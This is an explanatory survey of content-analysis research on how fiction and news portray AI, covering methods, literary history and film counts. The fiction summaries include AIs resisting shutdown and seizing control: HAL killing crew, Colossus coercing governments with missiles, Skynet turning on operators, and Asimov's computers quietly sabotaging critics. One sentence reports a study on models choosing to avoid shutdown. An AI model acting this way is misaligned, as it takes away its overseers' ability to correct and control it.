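# What fiction and journalism have said about artificial intelligence: the evidence from content analysis

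## What is claimed about AI stories, and how can the claim be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do the sorts of things minds do. Computer scientists coined the term in 1955. Writers had imagined such machines long before then, but most novels, films and television series about them have appeared since. Newspapers have covered the real technology over the same decades. Researchers in literary studies, film studies and communication science examine both the fiction and the journalism, partly for their own sake and partly because many suspect that stories shape what people expect of AI and what they will tolerate.

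One claim about this material comes up again and again. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

1. Hostile machines dominate fiction about AI. (A hostile machine is a fictional AI or robot that sets out to harm, rule or replace people.)
2. The press is alarmist about AI.
3. The fiction and the press coverage make people afraid of AI.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) reported in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* that many AI researchers and witnesses connected with AI development thought the public's view of AI was "unduly negative". They blamed this largely on Hollywood and on sensationalist, inaccurate reporting. They feared the kind of public hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s, and wanted people to hear a more positive account. Other witnesses said that researchers themselves exaggerated what AI could do in order to win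 grants. The committee's own conclusion was much milder than the complaint about the media. It considered press coverage extensive and important, and said it "occasionally can be sensationalist".

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge made a stronger claim about fiction alone. Their announcement, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), asked why Western narratives "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator", the killer robot of the 1984 film and its sequels. "Predominantly" is a claim about quantity, but nobody had counted the stories. The report behind the announcement, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts and said it was not a systematic review of the literature.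 It also described the stories in a more balanced way, with utopian extremes as well as dystopian ones. It gave reasons to expect an excess of menacing stories: stories need conflict, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios finance films that resemble earlier successes. These are reasons to test the claim, but they don't show that it is true. By 2025, a journalist could still make the point in passing. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) described short films backed by Google as an effort to show AI "in a less apocalyptic light than Hollywood is used to".

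Complaints about the press are blunter. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* recounts his remark and the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented that parts of the press favour frightening stories. *Dream machine* (2026) makes the broadest version of the charge, that public panic about AI is "largely manufactured and sustained by the global media ecosystem" because advertising rewards whatever holds attention. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times gave some support for the incentive, at least, when she told the House of Lords committee that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. The Reuters Institute article's own complaint is different, that reporters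 are too ready to repeat the industry's promises. The two complaints are compatible, because a newspaper can exaggerate AI's power both by being gullible about what it will soon be able to do and by being alarmist about what will follow.

The Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) presents a recent academic version of the claim about fear. J. Samuel and colleagues ran nearly 70,000 news headlines about AI through language-analysis software and concluded that the portrayal of AI as dangerous "has a profound impact on public perception". However, every method in their summary analyses text, and none measures how readers respond. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agrees that frightening stories have done harm, but he blames "very well-respected people" for painting a "science fiction narrative" of the end of the world, as TechSpot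 reported in January 2026.

One of the three propositions can be true while another is false. Fiction could be full of hostile machines without frightening its audience, or the public could be afraid for other reasons, such as the risk of losing a job. Proposition 3 is about causes, so counting texts cannot establish it. That requires evidence about people, such as experiments or surveys that compare film-going with fear. Such research measures risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be, regardless of its actual size.

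This distinction is easy to lose sight of. For example, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats thirty years of New York Times articles as a proxy for public opinion. That may be the best available proxy for decades without polls, but using it assumes the link between press and public that proposition 3 asserts, so the result cannot be used to test that proposition.

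Proposition 2 also cannot be tested by counting alone. "Alarmist" means more alarmed than the facts warrant. A researcher can count worried articles, but whether the worry is excessive depends on how dangerous AI is, which the researcher cannot learn from a newspaper archive. When witnesses told the House of Lords committee that the press dwelt on threats which were "still remote", they were judging the technology as it stood in 2018 as much as the journalism.

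The content of these texts also matters because developers train language models on them, including the fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that changing the amount and kind of writing about AI in the training data changed how often a model chose harmful actions, such as avoiding shutdown.

### How content analysis works

In content analysis, researchers sort texts or films into defined categories by fixed rules and count the results. Because the rules are fixed, another researcher can check the count by repeating it.

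A study begins with a selection rule, which determines what enters its corpus (the set of works or articles it examines). The rule might admit the highest-grossing films of each year, every article in a database that contains a given keyword, or the titles an expert considers important. Each of these rules skews the corpus. Box-office rank favours expensive action films, and an expert's list favours whatever the expert remembers. Keywords are especially awkward for AI because, as *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* notes, the term has no precise definition. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses articles that mention only robots or algorithms, and includes articles that mention AI once in a list of things a company sells.

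A study also needs a unit of counting, or what counts as one case. This can be a film, a series, a character, an article, a paragraph or a shorter segment of text. If a professor predicts disaster in the last paragraph of a twenty-paragraph article, a study that counts articles may record one alarmed case out of one, while a study that counts paragraphs would record one out of twenty.

The researchers then write a codebook, which defines the categories and tells coders how to apply them. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, used one to sort what people in eight countries wrote when a survey asked how they felt about AI. The technique is the same for articles or films. Their codebook for that question had 92 codes, among them "Useful", "Skeptical" and "AI takes over", and the team later merged these into the four groups named in the title and a remainder.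 Coders could give one answer several codes. An answer coded both "Helpful" and "Concern" therefore counted as both useful and worrying, and the groups' shares could add up to more than 100%. If the codebook had allowed only one code per answer, coders would have had to choose between the two.

Coding means assigning each case to a category, and either a reader or a piece of software can do it. Software costs little and can run continuously. The simplest programs look for words from a prepared list, and some more advanced ones still ignore word order. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared such programs, and large language models of the GPT and Claude families, with trained human coders on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The human coders consistently did better than the language models, which in some tasks also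 did worse than smaller and older programs. Models have improved since, and the study covered only one news story, so the ranking may not last. The more durable finding is that the team always needed some human checking to know which program to trust. Human coders can also go wrong by finding what Kunjar and colleagues call "coder frames", which means reading into a text the story they expected to find. For example, a coder convinced that films are full of killer robots will classify doubtful cases as killer-robot stories.

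For this reason at least two people usually code the same sample independently, and the researchers check how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks 10 as alarmist. They mark 5 of the same articles, each marks 5 that the other doesn't, and both leave the remaining 85 unmarked. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 articles, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had marked 10 articles at random, both would mark a given article with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,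 so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

The kappa of 0.44 is a fairer measure here than the 90% agreement, because the two coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 articles that at least one of them thought alarmist. Rare categories are hard to code reliably, and raw percentages hide this. If each coder had instead marked half of the articles as alarmist, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would yield a kappa of 0.80.

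A high kappa shows that the coding is reliable, meaning that other people following the same rules would get the same result. Because two coders can agree perfectly while using the same bad codebook, a high kappa does not show that the coding is valid, meaning that it measures what the researchers intended.

### Tone, sentiment and frame

Much of the trouble with validity in this field comes from confusing a text's tone, sentiment and frame. Tone is how favourable a work or article is to AI overall. Sentiment is how positive or negative its language is, whatever the language is about. A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject, such as business opportunity, ethical problem or danger. Kunjar and colleagues use a fuller definition from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who defines framing as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them prominent to promote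 a particular view of what the problem is, who or what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it.

Sentiment, tone and frame can differ within a single headline, as in this invented example: "Investors rush to back AI that catches deadly cancers doctors miss". Its sentiment is negative because "deadly", "cancers" and "miss" outweigh any positive words. Its tone toward AI is positive because the AI succeeds where people fail. Its frame is business opportunity, with investors as the actors and no mention of patients. Another editor could have framed the same facts as medical progress or hospital negligence without changing the tone toward AI.

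Software that scores the emotional charge of words would count this headline as negative coverage. So when a study reports that news about AI contains a lot of fearful language, it matters whether anyone checked what the fear was directed at. Samuel and colleagues added thematic judgements by human experts to their software's scores, which offers some protection against this mistake that sentiment scores alone do not.

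### Ten invented films

Even with careful coders and a sound codebook, the claim "hostile machines dominate fiction" is ambiguous, because it leaves open what the machines dominate. In an invented set of ten films about AI, four belong to one series and each has a hostile machine. One of the other six also has a hostile machine. Each of the five films with a hostile machine also has a helpful one, and each of the remaining five has two helpful machines. The series films sold 10 million tickets each, and the other six sold 2 million each.

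| Unit of counting | Hostile | Total | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Film, with the series as one case | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Machine character | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Ticket sold | 42 million | 52 million | 81% |

All three figures are correct, and the coders agree about every machine. The 81% is useful for studying what audiences have watched, since one popular series accounts for most of the tickets. The 29% is more useful for studying what writers invent, because a sequel mostly repeats a decision made years earlier. The 25% describes the machines themselves, most of which are helpful in these films. A critic and a defender of Hollywood could each quote a correct figure from the same ten films without realizing that they disagree because they are counting different things.

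The other steps can change the result even more. If the selection rule admits only the four best-selling films, every film in the corpus has a hostile machine, and the share is 100%. If the codebook has a separate category for films with both hostile and helpful machines, all five films with hostile machines go into it, and the share of films with only hostile machines is zero.

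## Where did the rebellious machine come from, and what else did writers imagine?

The oldest artificial beings in Western literature do as they are told. In Homer's *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC, the disabled smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who can think, speak and help him in his forge. In the *Argonautica*, from the third century BC, the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of such stories by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2018), describes Talos as the first "killer robot". But Talos kills only as part of its duty to guard the island, so a content analysis that put it in the same category as the Terminator would fail to distinguish machines that kill in service from machines that rebel.

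Cave and Dihal read these classical stories as simple wishes for a servant who always obeys and a soldier who never tires. They trace the start of the suspicion to the Middle Ages, when western Europe had lost the craft of building automata and associated it with Byzantium and the Arab world. In legend, scholars such as Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus made a bronze head that could answer any question. These stories usually end with harm to the head, which frightened people sometimes smash. The head only answers questions, and the wrongdoer is its maker, who has taken a power that belongs to God.

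The golem of Jewish legend is a clay man brought to life by sacred words to work for its maker. In the version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day, and its owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter of the word on its forehead, which changes the Hebrew for "truth" to "dead". One owner waits until the golem is too tall for him to reach the letter, so he orders it to bend down and pull off his boots. The golem obeys, but when he wipes away the letter, the clay falls on him and kills him.

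### A grievance and a theory of evolution

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the artificial being a grievance. The creature is flesh rather than machinery, but later writers about robots took the novel as their model. According to an essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University, the novel bears little resemblance to the films. Victor Frankenstein runs away as soon as his creature opens its eyes. It teaches itself to speak and write, finds him two years later and asks to join human society or, failing that, for a mate. Victor agrees and begins work on her, but tears her apart in front of the creature because he fears that the pair might have children. The creature kills his best friend and his bride only after this. It wanted company and turned violent after people refused it, whereas the films encourage audiences to see it as evil from the start. "The Frankenstein story" can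 therefore mean a warning about irresponsible makers or about monsters.

Victor's fear that his creations would multiply reappeared in a new form after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a newspaper there a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that people were doing the work of natural selection by building better machines and scrapping worse ones. He predicted that machines would eventually become the dominant species and people their attendants, probably treated well, as people treat useful horses. In his account, machines could take over without wanting to or revolting, because people would give way gradually as each new machine proved useful.

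Butler's letter proposed destroying all machines while there was still time. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country where a scholar's treatise had persuaded people to scrap every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler also included an opponent's reply, which treats machines as extra limbs that make people more capable. Since the book is a satire, it is hard to say which side he was on.

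Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, reviewed Butler and other early authors who wrote about machines that reproduce and evolve. Takeover by machines was the most prominent theme. Most of these authors thought machine intelligence would inevitably grow, though some hoped for an alliance. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and only for machines that evolve. Their finding is weak evidence about other machine stories of the period, because an author who starts from evolution will naturally ask what might replace humankind.

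### R.U.R. and the cheapest worker

The first beings called "robots" were made of flesh. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923, a factory mixes artificial tissue in troughs and spins nerves by the mile. "Robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Harry Domin, the factory's manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the engineer who designed the robots left out everything that doesn't contribute to work, such as happiness. A robot sells for 150 dollars and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Domin tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that his typist Sulla is a robot. To prove it, he orders Sulla to the dissecting room, and she doesn't object.

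Domin has a generous reason for all this. He predicts that within ten years goods will cost almost nothing, poverty will end and people will be "liberated from the degradation of labor". Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed. By the second act, ten years later, workmen in America have smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the workmen, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Women have stopped having children. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and manufacturers and governments want more robots. Then the robots publish a manifesto that orders all robots to kill every human being and return to work.

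The besieged managers spend much of the third act arguing about whose fault this is. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more like people because Helena pitied them and had asked him to. He believes these robots now hate humans because they know they are superior. One of them, Radius, had already told Helena that people do nothing but give orders, and that he wanted "to be master over people". Gall also blames the governments of Europe for teaching robots to fight. Alquist blames the owners, himself included, for destroying mankind "for profit, for progress".

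Gall's explanation is the one that resembles later films in which a machine becomes too human and turns on its makers. But it doesn't explain everything that goes wrong in the play, because obedient robots had already done most of the damage. Robot soldiers had killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and births had ceased before the manifesto reached the island. The ending also fits Alquist's view better than Gall's. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands, and humanity's successors are two robots who have fallen in love.

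R.U.R. is thus a play about labour and slavery as much as about technology, and other stories share these themes. *AI Narratives* (Oxford University Press, 2020), which Cave and Dihal introduced with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon, is a history of imagined machines from Homer to cyberpunk. It includes a chapter by Kevin LaGrandeur on artificial slaves in the Renaissance and one by Dihal on slavery and revolt in modern stories. In their earlier history, Cave and Dihal trace the robot revolt to a contradictory wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Someone who dismisses such a story as bad engineering forecasting may be right about the engineering but overlooks its treatment of labour and slavery.

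### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov began reading science fiction in the 1930s and soon tired of stories about robot rebellions. In an introduction that the University of Michigan quotes, he complained that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum the magazines had one plot, in which "robots were created and destroyed their creator". He called the unreasoning fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that anyone who built robots would build in safeguards, just as knives have hilts and stairs have banisters.

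Asimov described the magazines from memory rather than from a count of their stories, and at least one story about a gentle robot preceded his own. Eando Binder, a pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, published "I, Robot" in January 1939. Its narrator, the robot Adam Link, wants only to serve, but armed men hunt him as a murderer after an accident kills his maker. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) describes the series as an influence on Asimov. Still, the plot supports Asimov's complaint, because it works only if the townspeople, and probably the readers, already expect a robot to kill its creator.

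Asimov's own first robot story, "Robbie" (1940), is about a robot nursemaid. Robbie wants to look after a small girl, her mother distrusts him and sends him away, and he later saves the girl's life. As the encyclopedia entry on *I, Robot* recounts, the Three Laws of Robotics appeared in full in "Runaround" (1942). According to EBSCO, Asimov's editor, John W. Campbell, derived them from the stories that Asimov had already written. Kirkus Reviews prints the original wording, which amounts to this:

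1. A robot may not hurt a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless this would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this would break the First or Second Law.

Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls Asimov's laws a storytelling device: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Asimov likewise said, with relief, that ambiguities in the laws kept supplying him with plots. Readers sometimes take the laws instead as a proposal for making AI safe.

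"Runaround" shows how such a plot works. Two men on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium, without which they will die, but they give the order casually. Speedy was expensive, so his makers strengthened his Third Law. Near the selenium pool is a danger that could destroy him. The closer he gets, the stronger the Third Law becomes, until it balances the weakly worded order, and at that distance he walks in circles for hours. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, which triggers the First Law, and that overrides everything else. Nobody in the story is malicious, and Speedy nearly kills two people by following the laws exactly as designed. This doesn't fit the University of Michigan's page, which attributes all the evil in Asimov's robot stories to human misuse of robots and perversion of the laws.

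In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), computers governed by Asimov's laws of robotics manage the world's economy. EBSCO describes them as making human conflicts avoidable "while making themselves indispensable". They conclude that protecting people now means protecting humanity as a whole, which requires them to stay in charge, so they quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them. Humanity is safe and prosperous but no longer decides its own future. Asimov had set out to write the opposite of R.U.R., but he ended up close to Butler's idea that humans could lose control to machines that aren't hostile.

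### HAL, Colossus and Skynet, and the machines that stayed loyal

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills four of the five crew after reporting a fault that doesn't exist and lip-reading two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it. The film leaves the motive open. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) interprets HAL as having calculated consequences and concluded that the crew had to die. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick, explained in his novel that HAL had orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic design of reporting truthfully. In Clarke's account, HAL is caught between two instructions, like Speedy, and has no quarrel with humankind or wish to rule.

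In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer sets out to rule because its makers gave it the task of keeping the peace. The United States hands Colossus its nuclear missiles so that no angry or mistaken person can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the link, Colossus launches a missile and keeps up the threat until they restore the connection. It then announces that it will govern the world, because people left to themselves will fight. By contrast, Longreads (2015) wrote that the android hosts of the amusement park in *Westworld* (1973) simply "went crazy and started killing".

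Skynet, the American defence network in the *Terminator* films, acts from something like fear. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which turns the decisions of fictional machines into test questions for AI models, has Skynet reason that its creators are the greatest threat to global stability. In the second film, from 1991, its operators had tried to switch it off. The Terminator itself has no such motive in the first film. It kills the people Skynet sends it to kill, so the best-known hostile machine in cinema is, like Talos, perfectly obedient.

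Audiences of the same years also saw loyal machines. R2-D2, the small robot in *Star Wars* (1977), runs away from his new owner to deliver a princess's message. The owner's family has just bought him and his companion C-3PO from traders, and nobody in the film wonders whether robots mind being sold. The two are sold as workers, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, but they don't revolt.

*Star Trek: The Next Generation* took up the question in 1989. Data, an android officer who would like to become more human, learns that a scientist plans to take him apart for study. Unlike Sulla, he refuses. A court hearing has to decide whether he is property, and his captain wins him his freedom by arguing that a whole race of such androids, bought and used at will, would be slaves. The series also gives Data a murderous brother, Lore, who looks exactly like him.

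Writers also imagined machines that side with people. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a lonely computer with a taste for jokes helps colonists on the Moon overthrow their rulers. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published from 1987, benevolent AIs called Minds run an entire civilization, which the Royal Society considers the most sustained fictional picture of government by AI. In Japan, Astro Boy has been a friendly robot hero since 1952. Cave and Dihal write that every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart. This is a fair reminder that both traditions are old, but only a count could show whether they are equally common or whether the balance has shifted over the decades.

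### Four hopes and four fears

Rebellion is one of eight themes that Cave and Dihal identify in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. The themes form four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that comes with it, and the difference between them depends on who is in control. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal specify in *Scary Robots* (2019) that the scheme describes English-language Western stories.

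**Immortality and inhumanity.** The hope is that AI will let people live far longer, and the fear is that they will lose their identity in the process. L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* (1900) contains a small version of both. An enchanted axe cuts off a woodcutter's limbs, head and body one by one, and a tinsmith replaces each part. The Tin Woodman survives and the axe can no longer hurt him, but he has no heart and has stopped loving the girl he meant to marry, a change he didn't choose and can't reverse by himself. Baen's survey of AI characters includes him as an apparent AI but notes that Oz mixes magic with mechanics.

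**Ease and obsolescence.** The hope is a life free of work, and the fear is that nobody will need people any more. In *R.U.R.*, Domin promises such a life, and Alquist raises the fear in objection within a minute. People in the play keep giving the robots orders for years after they can no longer do without them.

**Gratification and alienation.** If AI satisfied every desire, including the desire for company, people might lose interest in each other. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), the student Nathanael neglects his fiancée for Olimpia, who listens to his poems for hours and says almost nothing. When he discovers that she is a clockwork automaton, he goes mad, and he later kills himself. Olimpia attracts him because she has no wishes of her own, so he has complete control of the conversation but no real company.

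In stories of **dominance and uprising**, the hope is that AI will give its owners power over others, especially military power, and the fear is that it will turn on them. Colossus is an almost pure example. Nobody can interfere with it, which makes it an invincible deterrent but also prevents its makers from regaining control of it.

In Dihal's general explanation of how the hopes and fears are linked, machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and these same qualities give them the autonomy to refuse. This explains HAL and Radius well but is less convincing for the other three pairs, because Olimpia has no autonomy and the tinsmith's work does just what he intended. People in those stories lose control of their own lives while the machines go on doing their jobs. The idea of control may still unite the pairs, but only if it covers dependence as well as disobedience.

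Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also looked for the pairs in a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. They showed respondents the eight ideas in random order, without mentioning the pairs, and asked which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation.

| Hope | Had heard of it | Paired fear | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | Obsolescence | 55% |
| Dominance | 30% | Uprising | 44% |
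| Gratification | 16% | Alienation | 20% |
| Immortality | 19% | Inhumanity | 13% |

Cave and colleagues take the similar figures within each row as some evidence that people recognise a common scenario behind each hope and fear. The figures are most similar for ease and obsolescence and least similar for dominance and uprising, which are 14 points apart. The answers about feelings are better evidence. Although the survey described gratification as entirely pleasant, with AI as "the perfect friend", 30% were concerned about it and only 11% were excited. The question on obsolescence mentioned relationships as well as jobs and so overlapped with alienation, a flaw the team acknowledges.

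The four pairs of hopes and fears classify themes but do not measure how often each occurs. There are as many hopes as fears because Cave and Dihal matched them, and the scheme would look the same if 290 of the 300 works were about uprisings and the other ten covered all the remaining themes. A work can also fit more than one pair. R.U.R. is about obsolescence until the robots' manifesto arrives, and about uprising afterward.

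## How often is the machine the villain on screen?

There is no official list of films about AI, so anyone counting the villains has to compile one first. Those who have done so counted different things, including passages of plot summary, robots, endings and single decisions. Machines behave badly in between a sixth and four-fifths of cases, depending on the count. The claim about hostile machines depends on the share of AI stories that contain one. None of these figures measures exactly that, but some come much closer than others.

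### Six vocabularies in 113 films

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) has the most precise-looking figures. These management researchers wanted partly to show colleagues how software could help them study many films at once. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) with keywords related to robots and artificial intelligence, excluded television, and ended up with 113 films.

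They describe these 113 films as all the films dealing with AI, but the list is clearly incomplete. In *Threat, liberation and relationship*, Kurpicz-Briki mentions a 2020 search of the same database for "artificial intelligence" that returned 735 hits. The list includes *Short Circuit 2* but not *Short Circuit*, and it has no films from after 2019. Yet it does include *The Imitation Game* (2014), a biographical film about the mathematician Alan Turing in which no machine thinks.

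Peiro and colleagues analyzed the films' IMDb synopses, which came to 565 pages, an average of five per film. They used Alceste, a program that reduces words to a basic form ("is" and "were" both become "be"), cuts the text into short segments, and sorts the segments into classes whose vocabularies differ as much as possible. A chi-square test then picks out the words most typical of each class by comparing how often a word occurs there with how often it would occur if it were equally common everywhere. If a class holds a quarter of all segments but three-quarters of those containing "gun", then "gun" is typical of that class. The researchers named the classes themselves after looking at the typical words and passages.

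| Class | Share of classified segments | Some typical words | Some typical films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, door, shoot, gun, truck | *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, rebel, battle, imperial, planet | *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, artificial, robot, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, know, must, need, suggest | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
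| Rule | 11.78% | ask, matrix, answer, phone, why | *Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, government, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames*, *2001* |

"Production" covers missions to save society from collapse, "rule" covers systems that dictate how people behave, and "institution" covers AI controlled by governments and armies.

The percentages are shares of the text segments that Alceste classified, which were 73% of the total. The first two rows therefore don't show that AI is the enemy in 27% of films and an ally in 22%. The "antagonist" class makes up about 20% of all segments (0.2707 × 0.73), and the unclassified text could contain machines of any kind.

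The shares also count segments rather than films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis, and each sequel adds more segments. The corpus contains ten *Star Wars* films, which dominate the "support" class, and six *Terminator* films, which dominate the "antagonist" class. If the *Terminator* series had ended after the second film, the "antagonist" share would probably be lower, even with no more friendly machines in the corpus.

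A more serious problem is that the words typical of the "antagonist" class have little to do with machines. Peiro and colleagues list fifteen, and the only machine among them is a truck. "Robot", "human" and "artificial" are typical of the "relationship" class instead. The "antagonist" segments stand out because somebody is grabbing, shooting or running through a door, as happens in most action films. Two of the passages quoted to illustrate the class show how misleading its label can be. In the one from *Terminator 2*, a robot protects a boy by shooting at another robot. In the one from *RoboCop*, a criminal exchanges fire with a police officer who has not yet been turned into a cyborg.

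Some of the most famous hostile machines are in other classes. HAL and Colossus are both in "institution", among the computers and presidents. The machines that enslave humankind in *The Matrix* (1999) are in "rule", where the typical words include "phone" and "answer".

Peiro and colleagues also arranged the classes along two axes using correspondence analysis, which places classes close together when their vocabularies are similar. They interpret one axis, which accounts for 26% of the variation, as running from machines that act for humanity to machines that act against it. This interpretation has the same weakness as the class names. A synopsis is placed at the friendly end because its wording resembles that of *Star Wars*, whether or not a machine helps anyone in it.

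"Antagonist" and "support" are both vocabularies of combat, and together they make up 49% of the classified text in these synopses, so about half of that text is about fighting. Only a reader can code who started the fight and which side the machines are on.

### Counting robots

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) made that sort of judgement about individual robots. They build social robots at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and wanted to know what films have led the public to expect. They chose 134 films, mainly for their current popularity, each with at least one robot and an IMDb rating above 5. About a third were from the most recent five years, and fewer than 6% from before 1980. Nearly all were in English, and the team regretted the near-absence of Japanese animation.

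In these films they found 108 different robots, 59 of them servants or assistants. Forty-nine of these showed considerable loyalty to their owners and ten (17%) did not. No other count is as favourable to the machines. If the standard robot story were about servants revolting, we would expect many more than ten to be disloyal.

However, the categories may have helped produce this result. Saffari and colleagues divided general-purpose service robots into "Servants", who stay in service until the end of the story, and "Freedmen", who leave it. Freedmen account for about 15% of their cases, but the article doesn't make clear whether the 59 include them. If not, the measure of loyalty excludes many of the robots that left their owners. The sorting is also debatable. The article gives Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), as an example of a Servant, although she leaves her owner at the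 end of the film. The team tagged the robots themselves and reported no kappa or other measure of agreement, so it is hard to know how many other cases were as doubtful.

Loyalty is also a poor measure of harm, as Talos shows. Saffari and colleagues also classed each robot's overall behaviour as good, evil, both, neutral or that of a mere tool, and left eight robots unclassified. This would be more useful for measuring villainy, but they published the result as a radar chart divided by role, without totals in the text.

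The list includes each robot only once, however many films it appears in, to limit the influence of long series. This worked better for *Star Wars*, where R2-D2 and C-3PO return in film after film, than for *Terminator*, whose films keep introducing new models. *Terminator* therefore has six entries, while *Star Wars*, with far more films, has four.

In *Robots in movies*, Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, meaning robots that interact with people, and treated each franchise as one case. Portrayals tended toward two extremes, with robots either exceptionally sociable and friends with humans, or violent, destructive and in conflict with them. The sociable extreme was slightly more common.

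With only 34 cases, a slight lead may amount to a few titles, and another selection of films could reverse it. The rules also somewhat favour the friendly side, since a franchise with six murderous robots can count only once, and the requirement that the robot be social excludes a missile-control computer like Colossus. The polarisation is probably the more reliable finding. It also means that averages can mislead here, because a corpus of half devoted friends and half murderers would have a neutral average without containing a single neutral robot.

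### Storylines and endings

In her 2024 book, *Artificial Intelligence in Film*, Nadine Hammele classified Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s by the kind of story they tell about the machine. According to Kurpicz-Briki's summary, Hammele used a narrow definition of AI that excluded cyborgs, robots from alien planets and other artificial beings. This rules out RoboCop and the Transformers, and leaves a corpus closer to what people usually mean by films about AI.

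She distinguished three main storylines:

| Storyline | Variants | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | AI endangers society (15) or individuals (14) | 29 |
| Liberation | AI resembling an adult (11) or a young person (10) escapes from people | 21 |
| Relationship | Romance (13), friendship (4), parent and child (3) | 20 |

If no film appears in more than one row, the rows add up to 70 films, and the machine is a threat in 29 of them (41%). The AI is evil in these threat stories and good in the 21 liberation stories, where people want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. In the relationship stories the machine is harder to judge. A machine that endangers all of society, as Skynet does, appears in only 15 of the 70 films (21%). That is far less than "predominantly", the word the Royal Society used for figures like the Terminator.

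Films in which AI poses no threat can still take a dim view of it. Kurpicz-Briki reports that the romances and parent-child relationships between people and AIs eventually fail. Friendships do better, but they begin with the human rejecting the machine, and the two come together only through a joint mission. She also cites another book from 2024, P. Murphy's *AI in the Movies*, which concludes that films usually portray AI negatively or ambivalently and rarely neutrally. How unfavorable that is overall depends on how many of the films are only ambivalent.

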